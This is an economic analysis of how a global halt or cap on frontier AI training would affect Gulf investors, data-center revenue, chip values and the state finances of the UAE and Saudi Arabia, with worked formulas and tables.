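If the rough estimate of MGX's Anthropic stake is right, a 56% fall would cost MGX about $15 billion and leave it with shares worth nearly $12 billion, still more than it paid. The same fall would take $2.8 billion from a $5 billion Emirati investment in the new OpenAI round. Outside investors would bear some of MGX's losses, because Abu Dhabi raised money from them for MGX's latest fund (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

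### How markets reacted in 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown on a Saturday in September, and markets reacted the following Monday. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips, fell 6%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply electrical equipment for data centers, also fell, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

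Among the biggest buyers of chips, Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large cloud companies could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell.

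This fits the idea that a halt hurts companies that depend on growth in computing and spares those that can profit from what they already own. Microsoft's shareholders might be pleased if it dropped its plans for a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi. But a halt would be bad for the Gulf, because G42 and Khazna are trying to sell new capacity to the companies that Luria expects to stop adding it.

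Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly listed in September, so there is no direct measure of how investors thought a halt would affect a lab. The closest substitute is SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, whose shares fell 10% to 13%, depending on the report. SoftBank also has a lot of debt and owns most of the chip designer Arm, so its shares tend to move more than the value of its OpenAI stake.

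Other news was also pushing prices down that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Higher rates particularly hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future. But higher rates do not easily explain why Microsoft rose while Nvidia fell, so the call for a slowdown probably caused at least part of that difference.

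The falls are also weak evidence of how much a real halt would cost, because few investors expected one. If a cap would cut a lab's value by 56%, and the call raised the chance of a cap by 5 percentage points, the lab's shares should fall by only about 3%. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced plans to stop training.

The only direct test of a short delay came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), whereas the method in the example would predict a fall of about 1%. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend and newly listed shares often swing by several percent. Still, it suggests that investors did not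 see a wait of a few weeks as a disaster.

### Selling shares is easier than selling a data center

A fund that expects a halt can sell listed shares to someone who doesn't. Anthropic and SpaceX are both listed now, and international negotiations over a halt would probably take months, which would give MGX and Humain some time to sell. Data centers can be sold too, as Aligned was, but a sale takes months and needs a buyer willing to take over the building, its debts and its tenants. Abu Dhabi also wants an AI industry at home, so selling its main campus to foreigners would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

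Gulf funds could still have trouble selling their shares before a halt. Investors who bought before a listing usually agree not to sell for several months afterward. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, so until then a fund has to find a private buyer, and few would pay a good price once a halt looked likely. A holding worth more than $20 billion is also hard to sell quickly without pushing the price down. If a Gulf government were taking part in negotiations over a halt, sales by its fund could lead to accusations of insider trading.

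### Why owning both does not spread the risk

MGX has bought shares in three competing labs, which protects it fairly well against the chance that one of them falls behind. But a global halt on training would lower the value of all three labs at once, and of the data centers they rent.

Suppose a fund's lab shares and its data centers each have a 10% chance of losing half their value over the next few years. The chance of both losses would be 1% if their causes were unrelated, but 10% if a training halt were the only cause of both, even though the average loss would be the same.

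Contracts also link these holdings. OpenAI is one of MGX's investments and the main tenant at Stargate UAE. It relies on new funding to pay for computing, so a halt that made investors unwilling to fund it could also leave it unable to pay its rent in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing from SpaceX, and MGX owns shares in both. If Anthropic cut its spending to protect its profits, SpaceX would lose some revenue.

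Contracts can also offset a loss. If OpenAI had to keep paying for chips in Abu Dhabi that it could not use, its shareholders would lose and G42 would gain. MGX owns only a small part of OpenAI, so most of that loss would fall on other shareholders. Abu Dhabi would therefore do better to enforce OpenAI's lease than to waive the rent to protect MGX's shares, unless the rent threatened to bankrupt OpenAI.

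A cap might spare some of MGX's investments, such as its shares in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Businesses could keep using existing models under a cap, and specialized drug models might fit below it. But to offset losses on the labs and data centers, MGX would need large holdings that rise when AI companies stop building. Microsoft and Alphabet shares did so one morning in September, but by less than 2%, so MGX would need a very large holding in them to make up for a halving of Anthropic's value.

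## How much of a data center's value a halt would destroy

A training halt would reduce a data center's rent by idling some of the chips used for training and by lowering the price of computing, as idle chips worldwide competed for the remaining customers. No Gulf operator has published an estimate of either effect, but a rough estimate from a simple formula is that a strict training cap could cost a 1 GW site about a third of its yearly rent. The estimate depends most on how far prices fall.

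### A formula for lost rent

The formula needs three numbers:

- **t** is the share of the site's capacity that does training the halt forbids.
- **r** is the share of that capacity the owner manages to rent out again for inference.
- **p** is the fall in the rental price.

The idle share of the site is t(1 − r). The rest still earns rent, but at a price reduced by p. So:

Share of yearly revenue lost = 1 − (1 − t(1 − r))(1 − p)

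As an illustration, suppose t = 0.4, r = 0.5 and p = 0.2. Half of the 40% of capacity that did training finds new users, so 20% of the site stands idle. The other 80% earns 80% of the old price, so the owner keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the revenue and loses 36%.

The dollar loss depends on the rent. DIGITIMES reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. The early figure of $6.7 billion per gigawatt was too low. At $13 billion per gigawatt, a 36% loss is $4.7 billion per gigawatt a year, and the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would earn about $2.6 billion a year before any halt.

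The formula treats all rents as if they could change immediately. Under a fixed rent, the tenant would bear part of the loss for the first few years.

### How much capacity does training

The leading labs use half or more of their compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts R&D at about 60%. Anthropic's R&D share may have grown since. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates from the filing that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

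Training's share is lower across the whole industry, and it is falling. In April 2026, Futurum Group, a technology research firm, estimated that training made up 41.4% of spending on AI infrastructure, down from 73.9% in 2022, and forecast that it would fall to 28.3% by 2030. If that forecast is right, a halt would do less damage to a Gulf site that opens in 2030 than to one that opens now.

A cap might also allow much of the R&D to continue. Epoch AI studied three AI companies and found that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, use a small share of R&D compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and many of those would fit under a high cap. But labs run many experiments to prepare for a bigger run, and they would have less reason to run these if the bigger run were illegal. For a site rented by a frontier lab, t might therefore be as low as 0.1 if only the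 final runs stopped and as high as 0.65 if nearly all R&D did.

### Who would rent the idle chips

When chips are scarce, the owner of a training site can find a new tenant quickly. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI's rivals wanted more chips at the time, whereas in a global halt every lab would have chips to spare at once.

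A halt would create a large surplus of AI chips, though most of the world's chips would be unaffected. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of their compute went to R&D, stopping all of that R&D would free less than a quarter of the world's total.

Growing demand could absorb this surplus fairly soon. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If demand for inference grew at that rate and nobody added chips, it would fill the freed quarter in three to four months. But builders would finish sites they had already started, so the surplus would last longer. Owners of new sites without firm tenants would suffer most, and in 2027 and 2028 some of those sites will be in the Gulf.

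### How far rents could fall

Chip rents have moved by 20% or more several times without any halt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows the yearly rate for an H100 falling from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. The rate has since recovered. In early September 2026 the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A p of 0.2 would therefore slightly more than cancel that month's rise.

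Even the current price of renting an H100 is uncertain. In mid-October, one index of actual deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

As a rough calculation, if a quarter of the world's compute moved from training to inference, inference users would have a third more of it. Owners would have to cut prices by 25% to sell it all if those users' total spending stayed the same. If demand were twice as responsive to price, a cut of about 13% would be enough, and if it were half as responsive, the cut would have to be 44%.

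Rents for whole sites vary far more than rents for single chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, calculate that a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips costs a tenant $12 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour. They estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion. But a tenant that wants a very large block of capacity within a few months may pay SpaceX, xAI's owner, as much as $50 billion.

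These high rents are also the least secure, because SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google let the tenant cancel with 90 days' notice. If a halt ended the shortage, SpaceX's rent could drop 76%, from $50 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. A Gulf owner with a long contract at $13 billion per gigawatt has a much smaller shortage premium to lose.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other two at their values in the example.

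| Input | Range | Revenue lost at the low end | Revenue lost at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share (t) | 0.1 to 0.65 | 24% | 46% |
| Share rented out again (r) | 0 to 1 | 52% | 20% |
| Price fall (p) | 0 to 0.5 | 20% | 60% |

Price matters most because it affects the whole site, including chips that never did any training. In the example, a further 10-point fall in price would cut the owner's revenue by 8 points, while a training share 10 points higher would cut it by only 4. An owner can also fill more of the site by charging less, so a high r may come with a high p.

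A training halt could therefore still reduce revenue at a Gulf site that only runs inference. With t = 0 and p = 0.2, the site would lose 20% of its revenue.

### Chips last years, buildings last decades

Most of the money in a data center goes into computing hardware, the part that ages fastest. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and land. Per gigawatt of total site power, including cooling, the cost is closer to $30 billion, about the same as the official figure for Stargate UAE. The investment firm Bernstein estimates $35 billion per gigawatt, with 58% for computing hardware, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's figure is $50 billion to $60 billion.

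Chips make up an even larger share of the yearly cost than of the upfront cost because they don't last as long as the building. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW American site, each dollar spent on chips costs the owner 24 cents a year, including the cost of capital, and each dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. At those rates, $30 billion of hardware costs $7.2 billion a year, and the other $14 billion costs $1.8 billion.

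Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of such a site at about $8.5 billion, including electricity and staff. If the yearly rent fell by 36%, from $13 billion to $8.3 billion, the owner would go from a profit of about $4.5 billion to a loss of about $0.2 billion. The owner would still keep the site running, because the chips are already paid for and running them is cheap, with electricity costing only about $0.6 billion a year in the same model.

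The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The yearly cost is about $7 billion if they last seven years and $13 billion if they last three. With three-year chips, the site would only break even, even if no halt occurred.

To calculate lost value from lost rent, suppose the owner spends $1 billion a year on running costs, discounts future income by 10% a year and collects the same rent until the chips wear out.

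| Case | Yearly rent after running costs | Chip life | Value of that income today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $12.0 billion | 5 years | $45.5 billion |
| Training cap, 36% less rent | $7.3 billion | 5 years | $27.7 billion |
| Training cap, chips age more slowly | $7.3 billion | 7 years | $35.6 billion |
| No halt, chips age faster | $12.0 billion | 3 years | $29.8 billion |

The cap destroys about $18 billion, or 39% of the value. This exceeds the 36% loss of revenue because running costs stay the same. The whole site would lose a somewhat smaller percentage of its value, since the building, land and power connection would still be worth something after the first chips wore out.

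The last row shows that shortening the chips' life by two years would do nearly as much damage as a training cap. The investor Michael Burry has argued that big technology companies assume too long a life for their chips and so overstate their profits. If he is right, Gulf investors who own chips could lose a similar amount even without a halt.

### Why a halt could slow the aging of chips

AI chips usually lose their value well before they break, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity and new models often need more memory than old chips have. A training halt would weaken both effects. Models would grow more slowly, so an old chip could run the leading ones for longer. Chipmakers would also lose some of their best customers for new designs, since labs pay the most for the latest chips when racing to train a bigger model.

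Scarcity can do a lot to slow the decline. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet its rent rose in September 2026 because customers could not get enough newer chips. But a training cap alone might have the opposite effect at first, because labs would release many of their newest chips and customers who had settled for H100s could switch to those. The B200, a later Nvidia chip, rents for about twice as much as the H100, so even a modest discount on it could draw customers away. The Gulf's large sites are getting even newer chips, which should protect them from the worst of this.

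A compute freeze would slow the chips' aging far more, because few or no new ones would be available to replace them. It could also make installed chips more expensive. In the example, 20% of the site is idle. If prices then rose by 25% instead of falling, the owner would earn as much as before, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

A rise of that size is plausible. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). All this happened while the amount of new computing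 power sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, and a freeze would cut off that supply.

The owner would not necessarily get the extra money. If OpenAI has a long lease at a fixed rent, it would benefit from the shortage until the lease ended. Governments could also limit prices or ration computing. Chips eventually fail, so a complete ban on new ones would slowly empty the building, while a treaty that allowed replacements would let it keep working for decades.

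### The three forms of halt compared

The next table applies the formula to the three forms of halt, using a rent of $13 billion a year. All the inputs are assumptions from within or near the ranges above.

| Halt | t | r | p | Change in yearly revenue | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, only the largest runs stop | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −10% | −$1.3 billion |
| Training cap, the worked example | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −36% | −$4.7 billion |
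| Training cap, nearly all R&D stops and demand is weak | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −69% | −$9.0 billion |
| Compute freeze, first year | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −20% | −$2.6 billion |
| Compute freeze, later years | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | +30% | +$3.9 billion |
| Timed wait of 90 days | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | −7.5% | −$1.0 billion |

For the timed wait, t is 0.1 because 40% of the site stops work for a quarter of the year. Few customers would want the chips for only 90 days, so r is low. This row assumes that the wait stops all training. Amodei's milder version would cost the owner almost nothing.

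For an existing data center, though not for a planned one, a compute freeze could turn out better than a training cap.

### Money spent and money only planned

A stranded asset is an investment that loses its value early because a rule or market change removes its use. Only money already spent can be stranded. If a halt cancels a project before construction, the investor loses the profit it hoped for but keeps its money.

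The next table applies this to the Abu Dhabi campus. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt for that site and assumes that each phase is full of chips when the halt begins. The third column applies the 39% loss of value from the example.

| Capacity open when the halt begins | Money spent | Value lost under a training cap | Spending a compute freeze would cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
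| 200 MW | $7.6 billion | $3 billion | $182 billion |
| 1 GW | $38 billion | $15 billion | $152 billion |
| 5 GW | $190 billion | $74 billion | None |

An early halt would cancel a lot of planned investment but waste little money already spent. Each phase of construction puts more money at risk, so a training cap that began after the campus was finished could cost 25 times as much as one that began now. Abu Dhabi would bear only part of this loss if American companies own many of the chips.

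The table leaves out half-finished work. If Khazna had put up the next 800 MW of buildings and could not get chips for them, about $8 billion of construction would stand empty. A freeze a year earlier would cost much less. If it came a year later, the buildings would be full of chips whose value was rising.

The canceled $182 billion also overstates what Abu Dhabi would lose. Each gigawatt would rent for $13 billion a year and cost $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return on the money invested, which leaves $4.5 billion in extra profit. For the missing 4.8 GW, that extra profit would have been about $22 billion a year. But this assumes today's rents would last, which is doubtful when builders everywhere are adding capacity so fast.

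Tenants' commitments are partly conditional too. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's amended filing, puts the company's compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that comes with cancellation rights or depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, finishing the site or getting regulatory approval. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. If a builder counts all of a lab's announced commitments as future rent, a halt could easily remove some of that rent.

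### Would inference fill the space?

The values of r and p depend on how much people would use AI models that had stopped improving. Wade (2026) argues in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* that most companies are far from using everything today's technology can do. On this view, a halt would give them time to catch up, and their increased use would occupy the chips that training had left idle.

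The recent shortage of chips supports this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than costs were falling, and that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Microsoft as so short of compute that it can't make full use of its right to sell OpenAI's models. A company in that position would probably take over some idle training capacity immediately.

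Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from each gigawatt used to serve paying customers, about eight times the $12 billion rent. If so, the labs could cut their prices by more than 80% to attract new users and still pay the rent. But the estimate comes from a simulation and seems too high for a whole site. The two labs' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August, according to Epoch AI (2026), and they had about 3.3 GW between them at the end of 2025. That is about $32 billion per gigawatt, and less once you count the capacity they have added since. Much of the difference is probably due to compute used for research or free users.

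Others think demand depends on models continuing to improve. The labs' revenue more than tripled between January and August 2026, and Epoch AI attributes much of the earlier part of that growth to coding and agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Older models could not do this work well enough to sell it on that scale. If the next large group of customers will buy only when a model can do something new, a halt would delay those sales.

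Anthropic's third quarter is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Revenue growth slowed sharply (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals'. Customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This shows that a lab needs to keep up with its competitors, but not that customers would use less AI if every lab stopped improving at once, and a data center owner can rent to whichever lab is winning.

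The poor results many companies report from AI could support either side of the argument. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Middle East AI Economy is Facing Its First Stress Test* cites a 2025 study in which 95% of organizations got no return from generative AI. They may not yet have learned to use it, in which case demand will grow as they do, or the models may not have been good enough, in which case only better ones would help. The study is also dated, since it came before most of the growth in agents.

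Demand within the Gulf is less certain than world demand. Mohanad Yakout, a market analyst at Scope Markets quoted in the same article, sees early signs of real use in the region's public sector, but he thinks a lasting industry needs steady revenue from private customers. Governments could use some of the idle chips for their own work, but the rent would then come out of the state's budget.

Over the first year or two of a halt, unmet demand for existing models would probably fill most of the training capacity that Gulf sites have by then, but it is much less certain to fill several more gigawatts. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work. If that continued under a training cap, demand would have to grow about 1.8-fold each year to keep the existing chips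 busy, and by more than that before anyone needed the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus.

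## What the loss would mean for state finances and plans beyond oil

A halt in the next year or two would cost the UAE and Saudi Arabia little compared with their national wealth, because most of their AI spending is still to come. A strict training cap imposed after both had built everything they plan could cost Saudi Arabia about 7% of a year's GDP and the UAE about 13%, though the UAE has a budget surplus. Saudi Arabia has put less money into AI so far, but its government is already borrowing to cover the costs of the war.

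### The UAE's finances

The International Monetary Fund reviewed the UAE's economy three months before the war began. Its *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) put GDP for 2025 at $569 billion. The federal government and the seven emirates together were on course to collect about $161 billion and run a surplus of $29 billion. The budget would have balanced at an oil price of about $46 a barrel, and the country was getting almost $70.

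Oil and gas brought in 44% of the UAE's state revenue in 2025, down from 53% a year earlier, and the IMF expected the share to fall to 32% by 2030. Part of the drop in 2025 came from cheaper oil, so it overstates how fast the country is finding other income.

The war hurt the UAE's growth more than its budget. The IMF now expects the UAE's economy to grow only 0.2% in 2026 and then 7.3% in 2027 (Rahman, 2026, *IMF puts UAE back into growth territory for 2026*). In July, it still expected a budget surplus for 2026 because of good oil revenue and cautious budgeting (Middle East Insurance Review, 2026). The UAE has also left OPEC, which limits its members' oil output, and is now raising production.

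Abu Dhabi also has very large savings. Its biggest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), holds about $1.2 trillion, or two years of the UAE's GDP, according to Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026).

### Saudi Arabia's finances

Saudi Arabia's economy is more than twice as large, at about $1.3 trillion, but its budget is weaker. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that the government will overspend its 2026 budget by about $33 billion, on food stockpiles, support for public service companies and faster military plans. That overrun is more than five times the total recent Humain funding described earlier, including the $2.5 billion the company has yet to raise.

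Iran's war with the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Saudi oil production fell from 9.3 million to 7.9 million barrels a day. Revenue was still above budget because oil averaged $88.7 a barrel in the first nine months of the year. The deficit will be about $65 billion in 2026, or 4.9% of GDP, and the government plans a $51 billion deficit in 2027.

Taxes supply a third of Saudi state revenue in 2026, according to figures in *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), a Chinese summary of the budget. Most of the rest comes from oil, so oil's share is probably between a half and two thirds. The finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, stressed that non-oil activity had reached a record 57.7% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). That record is weak evidence of diversification, because non-oil activity had grown by only 1.8% by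 the third quarter, while oil activity had shrunk by 14.6%, which by itself raises the non-oil share.

The government keeps about $106 billion in reserves at the central bank, and Aljadaan said in November that it had no need to use them, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026). PIF is much larger, with assets of $913 billion in its 2024 annual report, but much of that is in Saudi companies and construction projects that it could not sell quickly.

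| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $569 billion (2025) | About $1,330 billion (2026) |
| Growth in 2026 | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| Oil and gas share of state revenue | 44% (2025) | Roughly a half to two thirds (2026) |
| Budget balance | Surplus of 5.1% of GDP (2025) | Deficit of 4.9% of GDP (2026) |
| Largest state fund | About $1.2 trillion | $913 billion (end of 2024) |
| Data center pipeline, spring 2026 | $46.1 billion, 8% of GDP | $35.3 billion, 3% of GDP |

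The pipeline figures, from EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC*, are far below the cost of everything the two countries have announced. The full Abu Dhabi campus alone would cost up to $190 billion including its chips, more than the $158 billion in budget surpluses that the IMF expected the UAE to run over the five years to 2030.

### Qatar and Kuwait

Qatar and Kuwait have less AI investment to lose than the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the war has probably hurt them more, because their oil and gas exports normally leave through the Strait of Hormuz. In October the IMF forecast that the Gulf economies together would shrink by 4.8% in 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*). The UAE and Saudi Arabia make up about four fifths of the region's economy and have done much better, so the smaller states probably account for much of the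 fall. Qatar's $20 billion venture with Brookfield equals nearly a tenth of its yearly GDP, though most of that money is only planned. Kuwait did not have a national AI strategy until 2024, and a halt would affect it mainly through its fund's investments abroad. Both countries have funds worth well over a year of GDP, which could easily cover losses on this scale.

### The possible loss beside these totals

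By the earlier estimate, a strict training cap would destroy about $15 billion of value per gigawatt at a site full of new chips. The table applies that estimate to both countries, assuming the state owns everything, including the chips.

| Capacity open when the cap begins | Value lost | Share of yearly GDP | Share of the largest fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 200 MW | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% |
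| UAE, 1 GW | $15 billion | 3% | 1% |
| UAE, 5 GW | $74 billion | 13% | 6% |
| Saudi Arabia, 3 GW | $44 billion | 3% | 5% |
| Saudi Arabia, 6 GW | $89 billion | 7% | 10% |

If MGX also lost $15 billion on its Anthropic shares, an early halt would cost Abu Dhabi about $18 billion in all, or 3% of the UAE's GDP. Most of that loss would reverse a very recent gain.

Both governments are used to oil price swings of this size. A 1 GW site that lost 36% of its rent would earn $4.7 billion less a year. The UAE pumped about 3.1 million barrels a day in 2025, so a $4 fall in the price of a barrel costs it about as much. A loss on the full 5 GW would equal a fall of about $21. That would be painful, but the market price in 2025 was about $24 above the country's break-even price. A Saudi loss on 3 GW would equal a fall of about $5 at this year's production.

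The funds might cover less of the loss than their size suggests, because a halt could also reduce their value. Alexander estimates that ADIA may hold more than $50 billion of shares in the seven largest American technology companies. Public and private investors from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE owned $860 billion of American shares in November 2025. If a halt caused the American stock market to fall by 10%, they would lose $86 billion, far more than Abu Dhabi could now lose on its own data centers. But shares in some of the biggest technology companies rose after the September call for a slowdown, so a fall across the whole market is far from certain.

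### What AI is supposed to earn

In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, argued that the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy. He said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. Few of them are customers yet. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* notes that G42's announcement of the campus included no export revenue forecast and named no overseas customers. The government had not set an official target for replacing energy exports with AI either.

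The official goals are to use AI and build capacity, and a country can meet both without earning anything abroad. In April 2026 the UAE government set out to use AI agents in 50% of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Alexander reports that Saudi Arabia is aiming for 6.6 GW of data centers within a decade.

Older forecasts are of little help in estimating the loss. In 2018, the consultancy PwC predicted that AI would add $96 billion to the UAE's economy and $135 billion to Saudi Arabia's in 2030. That was before ChatGPT and before anyone planned a gigawatt campus in the Gulf, and the forecast covered gains across the whole economy, not export income.

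A rough calculation gives Xiao's idea some support. At $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the full 5 GW campus would bring in $65 billion a year. The UAE's oil and gas exports were worth about $106 billion in 2025, so computing could in principle become an export of comparable size. The first 200 MW would bring in $2.6 billion a year, or 2.5% of the value of those exports.

Much less of the money would stay in the country than with oil, though, because Gulf oil is cheap to produce, while an owner of AI chips has to keep buying new ones from American companies. The campus's extra profit, estimated earlier at about $22 billion a year, is about a third of what the state collected from oil and gas in 2025. If G42 rented out only the buildings, it would need about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt to cover their cost, so total rent might be closer to $7 billion than $65 billion.

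Xiao's plan depends more on construction than on training, because most of the services he wants to export are inference. A compute freeze in early 2027 would hold the campus at 200 MW. Even if a shortage then raised rents by 30%, the site would bring in only about $3.4 billion a year, and the UAE would remain an exporter of energy.

### Which benefits need new frontier models

Growth in the number of large tenants depends heavily on new models, because labs rent whole campuses expecting to train and sell better ones. They need outside money to do it. Dario Amodei once objected to AI deals with non-democratic countries, but in a 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, quoted by Alexander, he justified seeking Gulf money. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. If no lab could train larger models, the labs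 would need less of this money, and the Gulf funds would lose some of their bargaining power.

The UAE's standing with Washington also depends partly on frontier AI development. A halt would make its offer of power, land and cash for the American AI industry less valuable, but would not reduce the value of its military help or its other investments in the United States.

Gulf states would keep most of the benefits of using AI at home. Governments can use existing agents for permits, payments and inspections, and oil companies can use existing models to plan drilling and predict equipment failures. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, reported $500 million in value from AI for 2023, before the current generation of agents existed. Alexander also argues that AI suits the Gulf unusually well because it can replace some of the low-skilled foreign labor its economies rely on. Software can already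 do some office work, but construction and cleaning would need better robots, and a strict cap might slow their development.

The UAE might eventually gain more from using AI than from renting out chips. Al Bayan's *«النقد الدولي»: الإمارات تقود التعافي الإقليمي بنمو 7.7% في 2027* (2026), an Emirati report on the IMF's outlook, puts AI's boost to the country's growth at 0.5% a year. If that lasted ten years, the economy would be about 5% larger than it would be without AI, which is $29 billion a year at its 2025 size. The state collects about a fifth of non-oil output as revenue, so its share would be about $6 billion a year. A halt would not end the boost at once, but the boost might fade sooner if models stopped improving.

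Some of the new power supply would also keep its value. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building a 5.2 GW solar plant with a very large battery. Masdar first planned to use the plant to make hydrogen for export, then switched its main purpose to powering data centers. If the data centers were never built, the plant could still supply homes and factories, leaving more gas for export.

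### Jobs

Few people would lose permanent jobs at the data centers. More than 5,000 people were working on the Stargate UAE site in December 2025, but a finished data center needs only technicians, engineers and guards. Meta has promised about 500 permanent jobs at a campus in Louisiana designed for more than 2 GW. At that rate, the whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would employ about 1,250 people in a country of 11 million, and 6 GW of data centers in Saudi Arabia would employ about 1,500.

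A compute freeze would end many more jobs in construction. In the UAE most of those workers are migrants on temporary visas, so many would leave the country instead of staying there unemployed. That limits the cost to the Emirati state, but the workers and the families they support would still lose income.

Skilled workers matter more for the long-term plan. Alexander cites a Boston Consulting Group count of 208,000 international moves by AI talent. About 6% of those moves, or roughly 12,000 people, were to the UAE, and about 3%, or roughly 6,000, were to Saudi Arabia. Workers who adapt existing models for banks and ministries would still have work under a training cap. Researchers who came to train large models might leave, but under a global halt they would struggle to find that work elsewhere.

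### Who could absorb a loss more easily

Abu Dhabi could pay for an early loss out of a few months of the UAE's normal budget surplus, or out of its funds. It can also change course more freely than most governments. Alexander points out that Gulf rulers can cut spending quickly when conditions change, although their concentrated power can also lead them into bad projects. The Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, so they could easily find another use for money that a freeze kept them from spending on data centers.

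Saudi Arabia's government could also survive a loss on Humain, but rescuing the company would compete with other needs for money. The 2027 budget raises military spending to $70 billion and cuts education by 5% and health and social development by 16%. Government debt will reach a moderate 35.9% of GDP by the end of 2027. About 90% of it has a fixed interest rate, and more than half has a rate below 3%. New borrowing is more expensive, and the government expects its financing costs to rise by 31% in 2027.

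PIF has less spare cash than its size suggests. In its 2024 report, it wrote down the value of its giant construction projects by about 12%. It has since sold its shares in Nvidia and Microsoft to focus elsewhere, according to Alexander. It has also brought Aramco into Humain, which is looking for outside investors. PIF seems to have more projects than it can fund. Building 3 GW would cost about twice the government's capital budget for 2027, which is $47.5 billion.

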